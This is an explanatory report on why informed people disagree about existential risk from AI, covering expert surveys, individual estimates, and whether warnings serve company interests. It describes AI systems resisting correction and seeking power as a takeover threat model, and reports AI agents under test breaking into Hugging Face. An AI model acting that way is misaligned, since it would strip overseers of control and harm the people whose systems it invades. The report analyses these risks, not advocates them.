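# Why well-informed people disagree about existential risk from advanced AI

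## How far apart are well-informed people on the risk from AI?

When interviewers and pollsters ask people who know AI well how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, the answers run from practically zero to near certainty. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Existential risk is the chance of one, and a person's estimate of that chance from AI is informally called their p(doom). In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that urged the world to make lowering the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. In this report, "the concerned" are people who think the risk is substantial, and "the skeptics" are people who think it is very small.

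The case for concern starts from the leading companies' efforts to build first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Engineers train a neural network until its behavior looks right instead of writing its goals line by line, and they cannot yet inspect it well enough to know what goals it has. The system may therefore be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers intend. Whatever its goals, it would be more likely to achieve them by staying switched on and gaining resources (the thesis of instrumental convergence), and people who tried to correct it would be in its way. If it were also far more capable than they are, they would permanently lose control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine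 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, hold the strongest version of this view. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes their book as arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on societal-scale AI risks, described a slower route in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, and power with them, so no system has to rebel.

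Skeptics doubt most of the steps in this argument. They think systems built like today's may never gain the capabilities it requires. If such systems do, progress will probably be gradual, and developers will find and fix the faults as they go, much as engineers did with aircraft. Skeptics also argue that a system could outthink people and still be unable to overpower them. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained as a microbiologist, made this last point about engineered plagues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He said that a working virus depends on sequence, temperature, order and environment all being right, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that a scientific claim has to be one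 that evidence could disprove, and she does not think the extinction forecasts qualify.

### Individual estimates

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at effectively zero. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has spoken of a "zero chance" by 2030.

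Geoffrey Hinton shared that Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10% to 20%. Earlier that year he had explained that his own reasoning gave a figure above 50%, but that he lowered it because other informed people thought the risk was smaller. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added, as International Business Times reports, that nobody knows how to estimate it. Because Hinton's public number is partly based on other people's estimates, it is not fully independent evidence.

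The 10% he was responding to came from Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems' goals match human values. Hubinger wrote on X in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. He was backing up Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a public warning. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likens the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10% and considers even that absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found its subjects through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation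 or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the risk at 99% or more in interviews in 2024.

### What surveys find

The people quoted in the press are a poor guide to what their profession thinks, because reporters seek out those with striking risk estimates. Surveys are a better guide, but how much better depends on whom they reach.

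AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences and in one leading journal. It got 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out only in September 2026. On the general question of how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts put three versions of the question to different respondents. Across all three, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

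The previous round, in the fall of 2023, drew 2,778 respondents from the same six venues, with a response rate of 15%. The median on the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median then doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only about two points. Concern probably rose, but by less than the doubled median suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents raise their answers by one step. One of the three versions of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The later round's 51% is at the top of that range.

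Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in the way the 2023 round did promotes the idea. A related worry is that people already alarmed about AI are more eager to take part, but AI Impacts answers this fairly well in its *FAQ* on the method. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed activists did not produce that figure.

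That last check also suggests that the median does not reflect much study of the subject, since people who can barely remember considering it give the same median as the rest. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and it considers the possibility that some respondents write 5% when they mean something far smaller. These checks also date from 2023, and the response rate has since fallen by a third. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

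A respondent can also give a 10% estimate and worry mostly about something else. In the 2024 round, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio notes that when a different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. That survey had a response rate of 4%. The AI Impacts respondents were also divided on the pace of global progress over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

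People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%; the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The organizers published no response rate, and the figures cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Nearly everyone who attends such a summit has already concluded that the danger deserves a career. Some readers objected that the guest list also leaned toward one intellectual circle within the field. The 25% is the median for a committed group, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of "AI experts".

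Self-selection can push an average higher still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of an audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The audience's mean answer before the event began was 50.5%.

### Different questions, different numbers

Hubinger's estimate shows how news reports can change the date attached to a forecast. The body of the Los Angeles Times article gives his horizon as the next decade, which runs to about 2036, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which ends in 2030. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, and credited the forecast to a whistleblower at Anthropic. Coxon, the man who resigned, had written of the end of the decade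 but gave no percentage, so the forecast combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline.

Even carefully quoted estimates can measure different things, and some estimates of "catastrophe" are not about existential catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and set the threshold for a catastrophic outcome on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad financial crash would count.

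| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% (Los Angeles Times) | Extinction | Ten years from 2026 | None stated |
| Irving, about 50% (SMARTmania) | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Williams, 70% (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| AI researchers in 2024, median 10% (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None |
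| Summit attendees in 2026, median 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None |
| Experts on 18 of 24 risks, over 10% each (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual |

Estimates depend a good deal on the outcome in question. If someone thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will take control from humanity, and that a quarter of such takeovers would end in extinction, the same beliefs should lead them to answer 35% to a question about loss of control and about 9% to one about extinction. Several summit attendees drew this kind of distinction. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, so people can interpret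 even the same question differently.

Estimates can differ just as much because they assume different conditions. Someone who shares Williams's 70%, but thinks there is an 80% chance that regulation or a slowdown will remove the danger, has an overall estimate of 14%. Some low estimates may rest on a similar expectation that governments will step in rather than on a belief that the technology is harmless. Other statements about the risk don't specify an outcome, date or number precisely enough to compare. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% or 40%.

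The wording of a question can change the answers even when the event it describes is nearly the same. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap. Small differences between figures from questions like these therefore deserve little weight.

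### Same question, different answers

Some of these estimates still conflict after allowing for all this. An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it, and extinction within ten years is one way for humanity to suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment at some time. Hubinger's 10% is therefore a minimum for his answer to the broader question, and it contradicts LeCun's effective zero however the question is worded. Hubinger and the median AI researcher both seem to say about 10%, but he gives it to the narrower outcome with a ten-year deadline and the researchers give it to the broader one with no deadline, so he is considerably more worried than they are. The summit attendees also gave a higher median than the researchers, even though they had a deadline and the researchers had none. It is less clear whether Huang and Hubinger disagree, since a person could in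 principle expect almost no danger before 2030 and a great deal in the six years after.

The clearest evidence comes from groups whose members were asked the same question at the same time. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at least twenty-five times as high as another quarter did. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads these figures as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology answered 60% to 80%, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports, while others called the risk low and the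 evidence very weak, and a third group said that too little is known for any estimate. At the summit, where people shared a field and much of a vocabulary, answers still ranged from 5% to 95%. Selection had raised the lowest answer well above zero but had done little to narrow the differences among the rest.

The Irish Times quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the scatter shows mainly that "we are clueless". She may be right that nobody can measure this risk, but pure guesswork would scatter answers in much the same way in every group, and the groups differ. Summit attendees give higher estimates than conference authors, and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, give far lower ones than either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with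 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Among them, academics were more skeptical than staff of the leading AI companies that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities.

This pattern has several possible explanations. The most cynical is that self-interest leads company staff to overstate the power of what they sell, and leads skeptics with products or research programs to defend to understate its dangers, though either might do so sincerely. Another is ignorance, if many skeptics have never met the arguments for concern, or if the concerned have heard little else. The 2023 survey gives little support to the idea that skeptics don't know the arguments, since respondents who had barely thought about the matter were no less worried at the median than the rest. Both sides may also know the arguments but start from different assumptions about how capable AI will become,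 how hard it is to control, and how well companies and governments cope with danger. Or they may disagree about whether a chain of reasoning about machines that do not yet exist can justify a number like 10%, or whether, as Khlaaf holds, a forecast that nothing could disprove should carry no weight.

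## Do people warn about AI because they profit from it?

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Politicians called for hearings and pauses. Many commentators replied that talk of extinction is a sales technique. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, complained that only two opinions were still being heard: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that people who say so are doing the AI companies' marketing.

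Commentators who say that people warn about AI for profit mean different things by it. The simplest version is that the warnings are advertising, because software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of useful work, such as running a company's accounts. The science writer Philip Ball makes a more careful case in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship" whatever the speaker intends. In an essay for Prospect, he observes that people in the industry who promise utopia and those who fear extinction both proclaim the technology's great power. If advertising explains the warnings, we would expect companies to encourage their staff to give them, and to give them most loudly to customers and investors.

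Ball's main complaint is that the warnings distract from fraud, deepfakes, copyright theft, lost jobs and the industry's power over public life, none of which requires superintelligence. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and argues that people who regulate for a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology in front of them. Ball also argues that describing an AI as rogue can shift blame away from a company's bad security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and many reports said the agents had gone rogue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that the engineers had mistakenly left the system a route to the internet. These criticisms could all be true even if nobody is lying and AI is as dangerous as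 Coxon thinks.

Other critics allege regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative radio host Erick Erickson argues that Anthropic is spending cash rapidly as it heads toward a share offering and wants Washington to freeze its competitors before open models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. If he is right, the companies' proposals should burden their rivals more than themselves, and people with no stake in the leading companies should have little reason to support those proposals.

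Two other accusations are narrower. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says doomsday arguments tempt the leading labs because the arguments help them recruit "certain types of folks". And Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups.

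### Are experts outside the companies less worried?

In the fullest reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the advertising, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He is not neutral, since he helped write a widely read 2025 forecast of where AI is heading with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the main people he cites. But most of his case rests on facts that anyone can check.

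He argues first that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them. His evidence is the latest AI Impacts survey, in which about half the respondents put the risk at 10% or more. He describes the respondents as mostly academics without company affiliations, and says 72% of them wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. This is a serious problem for the advertising charge, because the need to sell AI products can't be the main cause of a belief held by many people who have none to sell.

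However, the survey does not show that outsiders are as worried as company staff. Alexander gives no comparable figure for staff, and the survey probably reached few of them. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company staff took explosive AI progress more seriously than academics did, which suggests that insiders may be more worried. If they are, their pay might be the reason. But they also see new systems first, and people who already take powerful AI seriously are more likely to apply for the jobs.

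Alexander wrongly says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, as Alexander himself mentions two sentences earlier, though his warnings continued and grew more frequent after Google stopped paying him. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is the better example of an eminent outsider. Alexander also notes that LeCun, the only one of the three who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A reader who discounts warnings from people with AI companies has to discount LeCun's reassurance too.

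### What Amodei and Altman said before they had companies

Alexander next argues that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main evidence is a conversation about strategy on October 27, 2013, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and three others. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and he co-founded the company more than seven years later. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2014), published an edited transcript.

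The date is right, but the warnings were not the same. Amodei spent much of the meeting arguing that Yudkowsky overstated the danger. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then covers the universe with smiling faces once it has the power to. Amodei replied that this would be a very strangely written AI. According to MIRI's summary, he and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, found this class of failures implausible. Amodei also doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could inspect parts of it. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make gross mistakes about how the world works, and so would never become a threat.

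On the other hand, he was a young biophysicist with nothing to sell, and he clearly took the subject seriously. He thought a system would be dangerous if its plans included how people would react to what it told them. To keep powerful AI from manipulating people, he proposed limiting how many rounds of feedback such a system could have with its users before its designers changed it.

His position was similar in July 2017, when he was working on safety at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He disagreed with MIRI that this was the likely outcome, but thought it should be taken seriously at least "as a tail risk". He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer.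 He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the house never burns. He also said that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI and wasn't trying to slow AI down.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down together, and he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. His alarm grew as he went from research scientist to head of a company that may soon be worth more than $1 trillion. But the technology also improved over the same years. In 2017 his colleagues were training agents on simple browser games, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems. So we can't tell from the timing which change moved him, only that he took up the subject before he had a product.

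Sam Altman's early warning was much stronger than Amodei's. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out without ill will, while pursuing some other goal. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on the forum LessWrong, notes that he wrote this before OpenAI was founded. His case is weaker evidence than Amodei's because he wrote the post less than a year before the founding and may already have been thinking about starting a lab. Even so, OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no product, and a blog post calling its future field a mortal danger would have been an odd way to prepare the market.

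### Do the warnings help the companies?

When Anthropic filed for its share offering on October 26, 2026, it had to decide what to tell potential investors about the risk of human extinction. If talking about that risk helps the company raise money, its pitch to investors should feature it.

Anthropic's IPO filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also lists the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as hazards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk factors some of the most extreme in history and counts about 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

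The length of the list means little. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a material risk, so its lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. By Mills's count, the quantum-computing firm Quantinuum's list is 50,400 words long.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself concerned about existential risk, finds that Anthropic's filing mentions that risk only briefly, treats misaligned models mostly as a routine problem, and plays the danger down quite a lot. He wanted Anthropic to say more, which may make him quick to conclude that it says too little. Still, a company using the threat of extinction to attract investors would probably not confine it to the risk factors.

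Anthropic does advertise its own caution. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders say they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presents the share offering as a step toward reducing the risks. Anthropic also tells investors that failing to manage those risks could hurt its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Quartz had already described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". The advertising charge holds up in this weaker form. Customers who think AI is dangerous have a reason to prefer a supplier with a reputation for care, and Anthropic benefits from that reputation whether or not its founders are sincere.

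The companies don't seem to want their employees to spread alarm. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi says that labs discourage current staff from talking about existential risk, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He offers no documents, and Hubinger spoke publicly while working at Anthropic, so the discouragement can't be complete. But if the warnings were marketing, the companies would have little reason to discourage them, and employees would not need to resign to give them.

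The warnings also probably don't make the companies money. Big Technology argues that they encourage pauses in data-center construction and could hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings when both companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. Zvi cites a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. So far there is little sign of financial damage. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and Zvi attributes the slower growth to a run of weak models. The warnings have created a political risk for the companies, but it's too early to say how much money they have cost.

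The charge that AI companies seek regulation for their own benefit is stronger than Alexander allows. On Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will adopt outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. An industry-wide limit would protect it from losing that way. But a limit could also hurt Anthropic badly. Zvi puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and NDTV Profit reports that many of its costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. A founder who sincerely feared a race would also refuse to stop alone, because the others would carry on, and Anthropic's condition is therefore consistent with both self-interest and sincere fear.

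Amodei's interest in coordination at least dates back to his time at OpenAI. Alexander cites a New Yorker account about Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired there in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body modeled on NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Brockman evidently saw no commercial advantage in the plan.

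Regulatory capture can't explain why people outside the companies, or people who have quit them, want to stop the leading labs along with everyone else. But the risk of capture is a good reason to check the details of any rule a company helps write, since a rule can address a real danger and also benefit the company that proposed it.

The distraction charge is harder to test, because it depends on what journalists and legislators would have done otherwise. It makes little sense as a deliberate plot, since a company hoping to avoid rules on deepfakes or copyright would be foolish to frighten legislators into looking for AI laws to pass. People also don't seem to worry about one danger at the expense of the other. In polling that Zvi quotes, 80% of voters thought AI likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. But legislators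 have limited time. After Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares of MIRI had a meeting planned with one member of Congress, and about six came, with questions such as how much time was left. That may have left them less time for deepfakes that week. Ball's point about blame doesn't depend on the polls, since companies do benefit when the public hears about rogue machines and not about careless engineers.

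### What people gave up by leaving

The best evidence against the charge that people warn for profit comes from those who lost money, or risked losing it, by warning.

Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although Alexander says that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. In May 2024, after press reports about these agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back equity that former employees had already earned, so Kokotajlo kept his. His refusal still shows that he was willing to lose it, because he did not know then that he would keep it.

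Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned. Alexander estimates that Coxon was "likely" giving up millions of dollars. Anyone who changes jobs early forfeits unvested shares, and another lab might have made up much of the loss, but Coxon did not join one. He also left shortly before a share offering that could have made his stake far easier to sell.

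Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the other two. He left so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, but he was 75 and had a long career behind him, so he appears to have given up the least.

These acts are strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose one in ten sincere believers would risk $2 million over such an agreement, but only one in a thousand pretenders would. An observer who initially thought Kokotajlo was as likely to be sincere as not should then be 99% sure that he was sincere. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because pretending is rarely worth $2 million.

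The same act is much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose that 40% of researchers in Kokotajlo's position would come to believe in the danger if it were real, and 20% would if it were not. His refusal is then about twice as likely if the danger is real, so an observer who started at a 10% chance of real danger should move to about 18%. People also make sacrifices for false beliefs. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. A second or third resignation adds even less evidence if those resigning have read the same arguments and talked to each other.

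A sacrifice is better evidence of danger if the person making it has seen something outsiders can't. Ball doubts that Coxon had. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, and Ball says he could have made up the same story himself. Coxon has conceded that he finds specific scenarios very difficult to convey. But he also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which he was well placed to check. His resignation makes that claim more credible, though the claim is about what his colleagues think rather than about the danger itself.

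Big Technology is right that whistleblowers can gain from speaking out. Coxon, for example, was soon on national television. Big Technology adds that this does not invalidate their warnings. A person deciding whether to quit can't count on fame, and few book deals make up for losing millions of dollars in shares. The prospect of a new career might make resigning easier, but it doesn't convincingly explain the belief that led to the resignation.

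### What people gain by staying

Most of the worried people in AI companies have not resigned, and their incentives are less clear. Kokotajlo's $2 million also shows how much a lab can pay someone who is concerned about the danger of its work. Money has also been available outside the companies for people who worry about AI. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's main donors in 2017 included Elon Musk, Altman, and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through the foundation Good Ventures. Amodei came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members took AI risk seriously early on. A nonprofit that works on AI risk has to raise money from people who think the risk is high, so an expert without company ties may still have a financial interest in the subject.

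Guerrero-Saade's claim about recruiting is also fairly well supported. Amodei said he joined OpenAI partly because it was a good place to think about safety. The page that accompanied his 2017 interview included a notice that the safety team was hiring and an invitation for listeners to get in touch. But this kind of appeal works only on people who believe in the danger, and some of them later leave and say why. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in autumn 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

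The most damaging fact for the companies is that they keep building advanced AI. According to Erickson's program, David Sacks, a technology investor, and Vice President JD Vance have asked why anyone who believes AI will end humanity would run a company that builds it. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's capabilities could outpace its safety.

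The usual defense of companies that warn about AI while building it is that others would build it anyway, and that the world is safer with careful people among the leaders. People who worry about AI risk disagree about this. Alexander opposes telling worried companies and employees to stop whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause, but he thinks one probably won't happen, and that without it much depends on having companies that take alignment seriously. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Both think the danger is real, and neither runs an AI company. Since sincere people can reach Alexander's conclusion, a company's decision to keep building does not prove that its leaders disbelieve their own warnings.

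Money may still bias the judgment of people who warn about AI while building it. If they accept the argument for continuing, a worried founder can keep a company and a worried engineer can keep a salary, so both have reason to accept it on weaker evidence than they would demand of an argument for stopping. Amodei said in 2017 that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI, and he may have meant it. But he now has a large stake in the answer, and no one, including him, can check what he would think without it.

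## Would skeptics ignore a danger to their own lives?

People who worry about AI accuse skeptics, too, of arguing for their own financial interests, and some skeptics do have a large financial stake in fast progress. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang suspects that AI leaders who warn of doomsday have hidden motives. But Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that power large language models. Demand for those chips has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

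In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto arguing that people overstate the dangers of AI and that the bigger threat is one company or government controlling it. A column in the Financial Express suggests that Meta's strategy of supporting open models may have influenced him. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun's startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation before it was three months old. Nvidia was one of the investors.

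LeCun's financial interest is not clear-cut. He called talk of existential risk "complete B.S." more than a year before he raised this money, though he had a different stake then, as Meta's chief AI scientist. His startup also promises something better than products like ChatGPT, so a slowdown that applied only to companies making such products might help him. Huang's interest is clearer, because nearly every company in the race needs chips.

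### The argument from survival

The usual reply is that skeptics would die too. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. If AI kills everyone, it will kill the skeptics and their families.
2. Hardly anyone would put his children's lives in serious danger for money he doesn't need.
3. So a rich skeptic who privately thought the risk was large would want to reduce it, even at some cost to his business.
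4. Skeptics such as Huang oppose new rules meant to reduce it.
5. So they do not privately think it is large.

This argument works fairly well against the crudest charge, that skeptics believe the risk is large but hide that belief for money. It works less well for a catastrophe that leaves people alive but powerless, since a billionaire might expect to live through one in comfort. It also doesn't establish whether the skeptics are right.

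Skeptics' own lives are at stake, but that doesn't mean they have examined the danger carefully. An individual expert gains almost nothing by getting the question right, even though everyone would benefit if experts as a group did.

### What one person gains by changing his mind

Take a researcher who dismisses the risk but would put it at 10% if he studied it properly. Suppose that his change of mind, with everything he then said and did, would cut the risk by one part in 100,000, from 10% to 9.9999%. If he values his own life at $10 million, he gains:

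10% × 1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $10

If a skeptic values the lives of his wife and two children as highly as his own, he gains $40, barely enough to buy a couple of books on the subject. In return, he may have to give up his career, or at least admit to his colleagues that he was wrong for years.

If 10,000 researchers like him changed their minds and their effects added up, the risk would fall by a tenth and each would gain $100,000. But nearly all of each researcher's gain would come from the other 9,999 changing their minds, and he would get that part even if he didn't change his own. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

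The sum also shows a weakness in the survival argument. A researcher who secretly believed in a 10% risk would lose only $10 by keeping quiet, so fear for his own life would not make him speak, though his conscience might. Cutting everyone's chance of death by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people, and few people could comfortably keep quiet knowing that. Ordinary decency is therefore a better reason than self-preservation to doubt that many skeptics are lying. But decency can't prompt a man to look into a danger he has never taken seriously, because he doesn't know that any lives depend on it.

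The economist Bryan Caplan calls this pattern "rational irrationality". He developed the idea to explain voting in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001) and later in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. People find some beliefs more comforting, flattering or exciting than others, and they indulge those beliefs more when being wrong harms them less. Suppose one policy would leave a voter $10,000 better off than another. If he votes for the wrong one, he loses the $10,000 only if his vote decides the election. His expected loss is p × D, where D is the $10,000 and p is the chance that his vote is decisive, which is close to zero among millions of voters. For the researcher, D is $1 million (a 10% chance of losing a life worth $10 million) and p is one in 100,000.

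In a short piece for History News Network, Caplan says that warning a voter he will get bad policies unless he is rational commits the fallacy of composition. Voters as a group may get bad policies by being irrational, but a single voter's thinking doesn't change the policies he gets. People commit the same fallacy when they assume that, because an AI catastrophe would kill all skeptics, each skeptic must have studied the risk.

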